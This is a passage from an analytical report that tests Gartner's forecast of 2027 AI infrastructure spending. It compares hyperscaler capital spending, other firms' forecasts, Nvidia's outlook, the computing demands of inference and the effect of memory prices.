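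The midpoint between Gartner's May 2026 forecast of $1.890 trillion and its November forecast of $2.397 trillion is about $2.14 trillion. If the 2028 estimate is below that, the May forecast will have been closer, and Gartner's largest revision of the year will have made its forecast less accurate.

The result is best compared with the dollar forecast first and then with the 53% growth rate, because revisions to the 2026 figure also affect growth. If Gartner later raised its 2026 figure to $1.7 trillion and estimated $2.4 trillion for 2027, the dollar forecast would be almost exactly right, but growth would be only 41%.

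If Gartner has changed its definition of AI infrastructure by then, the $957.2 billion for AI-optimized servers would be a better test, provided that Gartner still publishes that figure. The $1.366 trillion for data center systems would be a useful second check. IDC's independent count of AI servers and storage could also show whether spending on that equipment grew by around 81%.

To work out how many more machines companies had bought, outsiders would also need a figure for how much server prices rose in 2027.

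## Do company plans and other forecasts agree?

Outsiders can begin checking Gartner's forecast before 2028. The companies that buy most of the servers report their capital spending every quarter, and other research firms, banks and credit analysts have made their own forecasts. All of them expect spending to rise in 2027, but they disagree about how much, and they rely on many of the same sources.

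### The four largest buyers

Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) totaled just over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally on the blog Platformonomics. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures in billions of dollars, except for Microsoft's quarterly figure, which is from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Microsoft's growth rate is calculated from the other numbers.

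| Company | July–September 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Guidance for 2026, in January | Guidance for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | 140+ (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **210** | **+84%** | **640+** | **720–740** |

The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total, which would be 35% to 39% more than in 2026. That growth would be well below the 53% Gartner forecasts for AI infrastructure and less than half the 81% it forecasts for servers.

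If the four companies kept spending at their July–September rate, they would still spend $840 billion in 2027, 14% to 17% more than their guidance for 2026. To reach $1 trillion, they would have to average $250 billion a quarter. To grow 53%, they would need to average about $280 billion a quarter, a third more than they spend now.

Alphabet and Meta already plan to spend faster. To reach the bottom of their spending ranges for 2026, Alphabet needs to spend at least $63 billion in the last three months of the year and Meta at least $49 billion. At the end of September, Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its capital spending for 2026, and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These contracts make a sudden cut less likely, but they don't show how much Alphabet will spend in 2027, because they run for several years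 and cover energy and inventory as well as equipment.

### Leases, warehouses and late buildings

These figures are not fully comparable. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its July–September results were for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. Fitzgerald lists Microsoft's $170 billion alongside the other companies' guidance for 2026. In May, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce used an outlook of $190 billion for Microsoft in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), and attributed about $25 billion of it to higher component prices. The two figures may cover different 12-month periods.

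Companies also treat leases differently. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, but its $220 billion guidance covers only cash spending. Subtracting Amazon's spending so far, leases included, from its guidance would therefore understate what it plans to spend in the last quarter.

Other arrangements keep most of a data center's cost out of the tenant's capital spending. Meta has a 20% share in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will fund the same share of the cost. Other investors will pay the remaining roughly $33 billion, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

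Microsoft spent less than the roughly $50 billion it had planned for the quarter because outside companies delivered some computing capacity late, 王 reports. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion for the same reason. The delay is not a sign of weaker demand, and some of the missing spending will probably move into 2027.

Not all of the money is for AI, or even for data centers. AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investment site, puts the four companies' data center spending at about $730 billion in 2026, but that is their total capital spending. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, about 65%, and much of the rest supports its retail business.

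Alphabet, which gives the most detail about what it buys, said that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. If other cloud companies split their spending similarly, about a third of their capital spending pays for things that Gartner leaves out of AI infrastructure.

### Oracle, China and the smaller buyers

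TrendForce's main forecast covers nine companies: the four above, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026. Subtracting the four largest companies' guidance leaves $217 billion to $237 billion for the other five.

TrendForce's forecast seems high. *Wall Street expects US artificial intelligence spending to top $1 trillion* (Ramesh, 2026), an article from July, reports that Chinese hyperscalers were expected to invest $84 billion in AI infrastructure, 60% more than in 2025. With that figure, Oracle would have to spend at least $133 billion for TrendForce's forecast to hold. In December 2025 Oracle was planning about $50 billion of capital spending for its financial year ending in May 2026. It has probably raised its spending since then, but the gap is so large that TrendForce is likely using broader definitions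 or higher estimates for some companies. TrendForce expects the four Chinese companies' combined spending to rise more than 80% in 2026, with the largest increase at ByteDance. ByteDance is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so any figure for it is partly a guess.

Neoclouds, AI developers, governments and ordinary businesses are harder to track, but sales by Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, give some idea of their size. Nvidia splits its data center revenue between two groups of customers. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, and AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing.

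The second group therefore bought 44% of Nvidia's data center products. Its purchases rose 195% in a year, while hyperscalers' purchases rose about 71%. A forecast based only on the biggest companies' capital budgets would miss some of the fastest growth. But hyperscalers' share of all accelerators is higher than their share of Nvidia's sales, because Google and Amazon also use chips they design themselves.

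OpenAI and its partners said in January 2025 that they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in a project called Stargate, and Anthropic announced $50 billion of American data centers in November 2025. Adding these sums to the cloud companies' budgets would count some spending twice, because partners such as Oracle pay for part of the equipment and rent it to the AI developers. The announcements also don't include spending figures for 2027.

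Demand from other organizations is uneven. In June, the market research firm Dell'Oro said that some industries and government-backed cloud providers were adopting more AI infrastructure, but that uncertain returns and a lack of suitable facilities were holding them back. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) also quotes the firm warning that some buyers may have ordered early to avoid price increases later in the year. Early orders would raise spending in 2026 and lower it afterward.

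### Where the buyers are

Ramesh reports that American companies account for about 80% to 85% of the world's capital spending on data centers. The Chinese total of $84 billion is about a tenth of what American companies planned for the same year. Ramesh attributes the gap to US export controls on advanced chips and to Chinese companies' focus on efficiency.

Gartner expects European spending on AI-optimized servers to be $79.7 billion in 2027 (Kelly, 2026, *European IT spending set for 9.9% surge in 2027*), about 8% of its worldwide total. It expects European spending on data center systems to rise 30%, from $129 billion to $167.6 billion, while worldwide spending rises 55%.

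The American share is the portion of spending paid by American companies, wherever their servers are. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run data centers in Europe and Asia, so the servers are more widely spread than the companies that own them.

### What other forecasters expect

TrendForce expects nine major cloud providers to increase their capital spending by 60% in 2027, to $1.531 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元* (2026). It also expects AI server revenue to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) covers both forecasts.

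The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings follows six companies: the four largest buyers, Oracle, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The headline of *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) gives S&P's forecast but doesn't specify whether it is for one year. It probably is, since 王 reports that the industry expects $1.3 trillion next year. In its models, S&P generally assumes that growth in capital spending will slow around 2028.

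Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to spend $757 billion in 2026. It forecast that capital spending on AI infrastructure in the United States would be $1.1 trillion in 2027, and possibly $1.4 trillion. JPMorgan forecast a worldwide total of $5.5 trillion through 2030, with no separate figure for 2027. Ramesh reports both forecasts.

The table compares these forecasts with Gartner's and IDC's, in billions of dollars. A dash means there is no comparable figure for that year.

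| Forecaster | What it counts | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner (November) | AI infrastructure, including chips and devices | All buyers | 1,563 | 2,397 |
| Gartner (November) | AI-optimized servers | All buyers | 528 | 957 |
| TrendForce (October) | AI servers | All buyers | 479 | about 920 |
| IDC | Servers and storage for AI | All buyers | 497 | – |
| TrendForce (October) | All capital spending | Nine cloud companies | 957 | 1,531 |
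| S&P (August) | AI infrastructure investment | Six companies | – | over 1,300 |
| Goldman Sachs (July) | All capital spending | Hyperscalers | 757 | – |
| Goldman Sachs (July) | Capital spending on AI infrastructure | United States | – | 1,100–1,400 |
| Dell'Oro (June) | Data center capital spending | All buyers | over 1,000 | – |
| Fitzgerald (October) | All capital spending | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | 720–740 | about 1,000 |

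Gartner's headline figure for 2027 is $866 billion higher than TrendForce's, mostly because the two count different things. Gartner includes phones, PCs and separate chip sales, while TrendForce includes land and buildings, but only for nine companies.

Their AI server figures are much closer. Gartner's is 10% higher than TrendForce's for 2026 and 4% higher for 2027, and IDC's total for 2026 falls between the two. TrendForce also expects AI servers to make up about 81% of all server revenue in 2027, which implies total server revenue of roughly $1.14 trillion. Gartner's client data puts it at $1.19 trillion, 5% more. The firms differ more on growth, with TrendForce expecting AI server revenue to rise 92% in 2027 and Gartner expecting 81%, because TrendForce starts from a lower figure for 2026.

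The forecasts of capital spending agree less well. Fitzgerald forecasts that the four largest companies will spend $1 trillion. If that is right, Oracle and SpaceX would have to spend about $300 billion between them to reach S&P's total of $1.3 trillion. To reach TrendForce's total, Oracle and the four Chinese companies would have to spend $531 billion, more than double what TrendForce's 2026 forecast leaves for them. S&P and TrendForce therefore probably expect the four largest companies to spend well over $1 trillion. If spending by those four grew at TrendForce's rate of 60%, it would reach about $1.15 trillion to $1.18 trillion.

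We can also use Alphabet's split to compare TrendForce's capital spending forecast with Gartner's equipment forecast. If the nine companies put 65% of their capital spending into servers and networking, they would spend about $995 billion on this equipment in 2027. That is 73% of the $1.366 trillion Gartner expects in worldwide spending on data center systems, which leaves about $371 billion for everyone else. The share for 2026 is 71%. The two forecasts can both be right, though this comparison relies on Alphabet's ratio from a single quarter.

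In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory and flash storage chips would take up 68% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2027. Alphabet spends only 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking combined, so memory could hardly take 68% of the total unless the cost of equipment rose far faster than the cost of buildings. TrendForce's estimate of server revenue doesn't depend directly on the 68% estimate, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat its forecasts as precise.

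### How independent are the forecasts?

Gartner, TrendForce and the banks probably drew on the same information, since they can all read the same company guidance and supplier reports. Two forecasts within 5% of each other are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the forecasters had used separate information. If Amazon spends less than it plans to, all their forecasts could be too high.

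TrendForce's revisions have closely followed that guidance. On October 13, 2025, in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), it expected eight companies to spend about 24% more in 2026 than in 2025. By November 6, after the American companies had reported their results, it had raised the 2026 total to more than $600 billion in *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025). It later raised the total to more than $710 billion in *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026*. In May 2026 it raised the total to $830 billion, this time including ByteDance, and again attributed the increase to higher guidance from American companies.

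TrendForce now expects growth of 106% in 2026, more than four times its first estimate. Over the same period, Gartner raised its 2026 forecast for AI-optimized servers by 60%. Both firms' earlier forecasts for 2026 were much too low, which suggests that they share sources or assumptions, since independent forecasters would sometimes err in opposite directions.

Gartner and TrendForce both raised their latest forecasts partly because of higher prices. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) reports that TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60% because it expects complete systems to cost more, shortages are pushing up suppliers' quotes, and some suppliers want payment in advance. The first two reasons overlap with Gartner's explanation that memory prices are making servers more expensive. Advance payment can move spending from one year to another, because a cloud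 company may pay in 2027 for parts that arrive in 2028.

The agreement between Gartner and TrendForce on servers supports their measurement of the market more than their prediction of how much companies will buy. Each has to decide how much of a company's budget goes on AI servers, and their figures would probably be further apart if either had made a serious mistake in classifying or adding up the spending.

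### What Nvidia expects to sell

Nvidia's revenue forecasts offer a supplier's check on these forecasts, because the company has to order chips and memory long before its customers pay for finished systems. In August it forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year, which runs from about February 2027 through January 2028. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75% in November, citing higher demand and more support from its suppliers.

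Growth of 75% implies revenue of roughly $740 billion for Nvidia's next financial year. Nvidia reported $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion for its second and third quarters this year, and it expects about $130 billion for the fourth. Its first-quarter revenue, calculated from the profit and margin in its second-quarter results, was about $82 billion. Those four quarters add up to $424 billion. Because the current financial year has an extra week, revenue per week would grow slightly faster, by about 78%.

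That is very close to Gartner's 81% for AI-optimized servers. The dollar amounts are also compatible, but only narrowly. Data center products make up about 93% of Nvidia's revenue. If that share holds, Nvidia would sell about $690 billion of them in its 2028 financial year, equal to 72% of Gartner's server forecast for 2027. The remaining $270 billion or so would have to cover the other parts of those servers, the server makers' margins, and every AI server built around chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. The remainder is actually larger, because some of Nvidia's revenue comes from networking equipment, which Gartner counts separately from servers. Even so, if Nvidia meets its target, Gartner's server figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

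Nvidia's outlook isn't fully independent either. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that customers' own forecasts pointed to Nvidia's growth doubling in the coming year, according to Fortune (2026). Many of those customers are the companies whose guidance Gartner and TrendForce read. But Nvidia forecast much less growth than its customers' plans implied because it did not expect to get enough parts. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* notes that the forecast could be too cautious if suppliers expand faster. The 75% is therefore partly an estimate of how much the supply chain can produce, which can't be learned from company spending plans.

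Before August, analysts expected Nvidia's revenue for that year to be about $570 billion, but Nvidia's 70% forecast implied close to $700 billion. Gartner and TrendForce both published their latest figures after that surprise and may have raised them because of it. Nvidia raised its forecast to 75% after both had published, which adds a little newer evidence in the same direction.

By October, Nvidia had also committed to $390 billion of purchases from its suppliers, up from $279 billion in July. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments at $540 billion, including those to customers.

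Only part of Nvidia's commitments is for 2027. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) assigned $87 billion of the $279 billion committed as of July to the 2028 financial year. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the current quarter, and at that margin $741 billion of revenue would cost about $210 billion to produce. The $87 billion covers about 40% of that cost. Some of the $111 billion in commitments added since July is probably for the same year, but Nvidia could still scale back much of its plan if customers lost interest.

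Customers' orders are more direct evidence of demand. CIO Dive reports that Amazon's cloud division agreed in August to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs. Dell, which builds servers for businesses and neoclouds, took $60.9 billion of orders for AI servers in the three months to July 2026 but delivered only $16.4 billion. Its $95 billion backlog would take almost a year and a half to clear at the current delivery rate, according to EconoTimes.

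A backlog like that is normally a good sign for the next year's sales. In a shortage, though, buyers may order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers, then cancel when parts are easier to get. Kress said on December 1 that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports. While the shortage lasts, nobody outside these companies can tell how many of the orders are duplicates.

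## Why does running AI models need so much more computing power?

Companies order servers based on how much computing they expect to need, but their actual need depends increasingly on inference, the running of finished models, which Gartner says is growing faster than it anticipated. Inference takes more computing when more people use AI or when a model reads and writes more text for each person, and less when servers process that text more efficiently.

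### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It first processes the whole prompt, which includes the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. All of these tokens are available from the start, so the accelerators can work on them in parallel.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the accelerators cannot start the tenth until they finish the ninth. For every token, they have to fetch from memory the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. They repeat this 500 times for a 500-token answer. The speed of this stage usually depends more on how fast the memory can supply numbers than on how fast the chips can multiply them.

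The accelerators also need a record of the text so far. For each token, every layer of the model calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps the model judge how relevant that token is to later ones, and the value carries the information they take from it. Calculating these lists again for every new token would be wasteful, so the server stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is:

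2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens × users

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Layers are the stages the text passes through in turn. Heads are separate sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

A model with 70 billion weights might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and store each number in 2 bytes. Each token then adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes to the cache, or about a third of a megabyte. The weights take up 140 gigabytes (GB), but all the users on a server can share one copy of them, while each user needs a separate cache.

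Suppose the server has 1,000 GB of fast memory, which can deliver 40,000 GB a second. The table shows what happens when the server takes on as many users as its memory has room for.

| Tokens of context per user | Cache per user | Users who fit | Tokens written per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 GB | 262 | about 10,500 |
| 100,000 | 33 GB | 26 | about 1,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 2 | about 100 |

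When each user has ten times as much context, the server generates about a tenth as many tokens. A company whose customers move from short questions to long documents could need many more servers even if it gains no customers.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon, launched in November, can handle 1 million tokens at once, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens*. Few requests are likely to be that long, and designers can shrink the cache by storing its numbers in fewer bytes, limiting some layers to recent tokens, or sharing keys and values between heads. The example already assumes some sharing. With 64 separate key-value heads instead of 8, its cache would be eight times larger.

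### More users, and more tokens for each

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, an increase of at most about 50%. Google's Gemini app grew at a similar rate, from 650 million monthly users to more than 1 billion in a year. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, collected Google's quarterly figures for the app and for its API, which other companies use to build Google's models into their own software.

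| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, monthly users | 650 million | over 750 million | – | 950 million | over 1 billion |
| API tokens per minute | 7 billion | over 10 billion | 16 billion | 22 billion | nearly 32 billion |

API use rose about 4.6-fold in a year, while the app's users rose 54%. The two figures cover different customers, so dividing one by the other would not give tokens per user. The investor Tunguz quotes Google describing the API tokens as "used by our customers", and nearly 350 of those customers had each processed more than 100 billion tokens by the end of 2025. A few hundred businesses can therefore add a lot of computing work without adding many users.

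Google's own products probably use even more tokens than its API. *Google's latest AI numbers are huge* gives a total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from the 480 trillion that Google announced in May 2025. The API's latest rate is equivalent to about 1.4 quadrillion a month. If the total includes the API, more than half of Google's tokens come from elsewhere, such as AI answers in its search engine.

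Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds tokens that users may never see. If a model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, it runs 6,300 passes instead of 300, or 21 times as many. The reasoning also takes up cache space while the model is writing.

Agents multiply the work again because they call a model many times per task. A programming agent might read some files, change a line, run a test, read the error message and try again. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, makes 50 calls, and adds 2,000 tokens to the record with each call. Because each call includes the whole record so far, the model receives 2.95 million tokens in total, of which only 108,000 are new. A server that keeps the cache between calls can avoid reprocessing most of the repeated tokens, which reduces the computing needed for the prompts by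 a factor of up to 27.

Token counts are therefore an imperfect measure of computing. If a provider counts repeated tokens every time they appear, a shift toward agents will raise its token count faster than its use of computing power. A token from a small model also takes much less computing than one from a large model.

None of these providers publishes figures that separate reasoning and agents from ordinary questions, but the limited evidence points to agents, especially those that write software. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, says that demand for the most advanced language models had grown explosively by May, particularly for coding and agents. Weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March, and *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* attributes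 the increase partly to coding tools. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market and attracts many programmers, so its growth probably overstates growth elsewhere.

### How much computing goes to inference?

Nobody has measured how the world's AI computing is split between inference and training. The best estimates cover single companies and rely mostly on financial figures reported in the press.

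| | Research and training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |

Epoch AI compiled the 2024 figures for OpenAI from news reports. They include $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. The 2025 split is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also relies on reported figures. OpenAI's computing capacity tripled that year, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, so the computing it used for inference must have more than tripled.

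Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference spending from reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40%. At that margin, providing the service would have cost $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch AI treats as inference. Inference spending would be somewhat lower if the $2.7 billion also covers other costs, such as customer support.

The estimates for both companies may miss some inference, because cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to the two developers' models and run them on their own servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this computing belongs to the developer, which earns money from it but may have no control over it. Epoch AI thinks including it could raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. If half of OpenAI's own computing goes to inference, that addition would raise inference's share of the total to 60%.

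Most of what the table counts as research and training does not go into producing the models that people use. Developers run many experiments to find out which methods work before a final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a small share of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments may account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they often leave chips partly idle.

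Training also includes a lot of work that resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, then adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely. The model generates these attempts token by token, as it does when answering a customer, but the cost counts as training. A server designed for inference can therefore be useful to a developer with few customers.

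These companies are also a limited guide to how others use AI computing. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing, including the AI labs within Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Uses of the rest include running or training smaller companies' models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose which posts and ads people see.

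Gartner's August forecast put spending on rented AI computing for inference at $23.3 billion in 2026. The forecast implies that in 2027 inference spending would grow 67% to about $39 billion and training spending would grow 43% to about $27 billion. Inference would therefore account for about two thirds of the increase.

In the summary of the same release, Gartner says that inference-driven spending will "grow 55%" in 2026, but the 55% is almost certainly inference's share of spending, not its growth. Growth of 55% would mean that inference spending was about $15 billion in 2025, or 70% of the market, yet Gartner also says that inference will not overtake training until 2026.

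Other firms give different dates for when inference overtakes training. The Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts spending on inference level with training in 2024 and at $23.1 billion in 2025, compared with $16.3 billion for training. Its total for 2025 is nearly twice Gartner's, so it must be counting a wider range of services. ABI Research's *Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033* puts the crossover years later, but it measures electrical capacity instead of spending. ABI also expects strong growth in fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. It expects fine-tuning to use 21 gigawatts by 2035, more than the training of new general-purpose models.

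The evidence from OpenAI and from both estimates of spending on rented computing shows that inference's share is growing, but not that inference takes most of the computing in the servers Gartner is forecasting.

### Cheaper tokens can raise or lower spending

Use is growing, but the cost of each token is falling. Epoch AI estimates that each year, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective, which lowers the cost of a given amount of computing by about 23%.

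Batching, in which a server works on many users' answers together, saves much more. In the earlier example, a server with one user and 10,000 tokens of context would write about 280 tokens a second, because it must fetch all 140 GB of weights for each token. With 262 users, each fetch serves all of them, and the server writes about 38 times as many tokens in total. However, each user's answer arrives more slowly, at 40 tokens a second instead of 280. Most large providers already batch requests, so the remaining savings are smaller than in this example.

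Caching saves work when many requests begin with the same text, as in the agent example. Providers can also send easy requests to smaller models, which have fewer weights to fetch. Rijo reports that in October Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they could use before. Google gave no reason, but the change should reduce the computing each free user needs.

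Whether cheaper tokens reduce total spending depends on how much usage increases. Suppose customers buy 100 trillion tokens a month at $1 per million, spending $100 million, and the price then falls 60% to $0.40. If the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly usage responds to price, is a constant *e*, usage changes by a factor of (new price ÷ old price)^−*e*.

| Elasticity | Tokens after the price cut | Spending after the price cut |
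|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 trillion | $63 million |
| 1.0 | 250 trillion | $100 million |
| 1.5 | 395 trillion | $158 million |

When the price drops, spending falls if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. At this price, use has to grow at least 2.5-fold to keep spending from falling. A company that uses AI to sort a fixed number of invoices will pay less. But if a company could not afford to have an agent check all its software before, it may start doing so at the lower price, which would raise its bill.

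Google's API processed 4.6 times as many tokens after a year of growth, so the total cost of processing them would have risen unless the cost per token fell by more than about 78%. Chips improving at their historical rate would have provided less than a third of that reduction on their own.

This growth does not prove that demand is elastic, though, because models also became more capable, and people would have found new uses for them even at a constant price. Spending by AI developers is hard to interpret for the same reason. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Computing became cheaper over those years, but Anthropic's products also changed completely.

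Elastic demand for tokens would also complicate Lovelock's view that demand for AI infrastructure is inelastic, because server buyers who passed on the full increase in memory prices would lose enough customers to reduce total spending on tokens. Both claims can hold for a while if efficiency gains keep token prices falling anyway, or if cloud companies absorb the extra cost because they are building for later years. They would be harder to reconcile if memory prices rose enough to make tokens more expensive.

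### Did inference grow faster than anticipated?

Gartner says its forecast is higher because people are using AI more, and because this growth exceeded expectations. Strong evidence supports the first claim. Tokens processed and numbers of users measure use directly, although companies choose which figures to publish. EconoTimes reports that Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens in less than three weeks after its launch, or more than 4 billion a minute. Some of those tokens will have come from customers switching from older models.

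Demand also appeared to exceed the available capacity in early 2026. Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power. By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

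But Gartner made most of its revision after May, and public figures do not show growth speeding up after that. Google's API use grew from 7 billion to 16 billion tokens a minute between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, or about 51% a quarter. At that pace it would have reached nearly 37 billion by the third quarter of 2026, but it reached only about 32 billion. Anthropic's spending on computing roughly doubled between the first and second quarters, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, and then rose by about two thirds. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, also found that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz expects it to pick up again.

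Gartner could still have been surprised if it had expected a sharper slowdown. It may also have better information from vendors and clients, but it has not published a forecast of tokens or total inference that outsiders could compare with what happened.

Much of the other evidence is about expected use. In May, Gartner said that cloud companies were adding capacity "in anticipation of the workloads" that AI models and agents would create. OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $800 billion. Such plans can lead to server orders years before customers use the servers, and they cover training as well as inference.

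The rental market began to weaken in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on that article. Short-term rents fell less, with the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 chip dropping 8.8% on the rental platform Ornn between November 8 and 24.

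Rents can fall for reasons other than lower AI use. 财联社 partly attributes the fall to new US export controls, because chips that sellers can no longer send abroad add to the supply at home. It also cites higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers, which can stop a company from using chips even when it has customers waiting.

The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* fits Gartner's explanation less well. Brokers told the publication that some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out computing power they had already committed to rent themselves. Those start-ups had evidently expected more work than they got, or had reserved more computing power than they needed while it was scarce.

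SpaceX, which rents out some of its servers, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices were still rising for the large clusters used to train big models. As a seller, Musk has an interest in high prices, but if he is right, computing for training, not inference, was the tightest part of the market in late November.

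## Why do memory prices raise the cost of AI servers, and by how much?

Worldwide memory chip revenue was $220 billion in 2025, and Gartner (2026) expects it to reach $1,076 billion in 2027. AI servers need a lot of memory, so part of that revenue will come from their buyers.

An AI server uses several types of memory. DRAM, the working memory, holds the numbers a processor currently needs and loses them when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the accelerators, is made of stacked DRAM chips. Solid-state drives store models and documents in NAND flash, which keeps its contents without power.

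The table shows Gartner's August forecast in billions of dollars, with growth rates calculated from it.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 220 | 837 | 1,076 | 280% | 28% |
| All other chips | 589 | 718 | 864 | 22% | 20% |

The consulting firm Deloitte (2026) found that the growth in memory sales mainly reflects higher prices and that the number of bits chipmakers ship has grown little. Chipmakers are producing far less than four times as much memory as they did in 2025.

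### Why the chips are scarce

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. In the mid-1990s there were about 20 significant suppliers, according to *Memory Mania*, a history of the industry from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026). One company's DRAM is much like another's, so suppliers compete on cost, and many of those that fell behind went bankrupt when prices dropped. The survivors have learned to be wary of building too many factories.

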